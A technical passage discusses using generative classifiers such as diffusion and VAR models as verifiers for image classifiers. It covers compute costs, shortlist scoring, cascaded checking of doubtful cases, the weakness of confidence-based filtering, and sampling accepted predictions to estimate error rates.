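The diffusion classifier needed about 100,000 times as much computation as the ResNet-50 and was slightly less accurate on ordinary images. It did better on sketches, but A-VARC+ did not, so Chen and colleagues suspect that the robustness comes from learning to remove noise rather than from modelling p(x|y). The CivilComments result is evidence against this, because the generative classifier there was an autoregressive language model and still did better on the worst group. The ResNet-50's 2.0% on ImageNet-A exaggerates the gap, because the dataset's creators chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

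Much of the computation goes into scoring every label, which a verifier can avoid by scoring only a shortlist from the original classifier. A basic VAR classifier needs 14,105 GFLOPs for 100 labels, or about 141 per label. Comparing the ResNet-50's five most probable labels would take about 705 GFLOPs, less than a sixth of what A-VARC+ needs. Comparing labels for the same image also removes the effect of image complexity, which a threshold on p(x|ŷ) doesn't. However, the verifier can't select a label missing from the shortlist, and it still needs a separate test for unfamiliar inputs.

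Two of Chen and colleagues' improvements could also help such a verifier. The first is extra training that raises the likelihood under the right label and lowers it under a wrong one. It increased the basic model's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.7% without adding computation when the model is used. It also strengthens the label's influence, which Fetaya and colleagues had found to be weak in earlier models. The second improvement addresses unstable scores, since a change too small to see altered 69% of an image's tokens. Averaging the likelihood over ten slightly altered versions of the image raised accuracy to 88.3%.

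### Checking only the doubtful cases

If a fast score sends only a share h of inputs to a slow verifier, the average extra time per input is h times the verifier's running time. With h at 10%, the faster version of DiffGuard would add an average of 0.19 seconds per image instead of 1.9. Gao and colleagues combined DiffGuard with faster detectors in this way.

In formal verification, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) first uses the method that needs the least computation to try to prove that a network's label is stable, and turns to more demanding methods only if the proof fails. Stopping at the first proof is safe because a proof from any of the methods is equally valid. But a classifier's high confidence doesn't prove that its label is correct, so a system that skips the second check whenever MSP is high will miss every confident mistake. In Bomatter and Gouk's experiment on brain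 recordings, MSP accepted about 90% of the distorted recordings, so a filter based on MSP would have sent only about a tenth of them to the detector that could recognise them.

The first stage should therefore include a test for unfamiliar inputs that takes little compute, such as one based on the distance between features, and send a case onwards if either signal is poor. Engineers also need to know how many errors pass both stages, which the verifier can't measure. When Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a language model on corrections of the answers its verifier had rejected, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Having people label a random sample of accepted predictions would have revealed the gap. If experts check 1,000 accepted cases and find 20 errors, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%.
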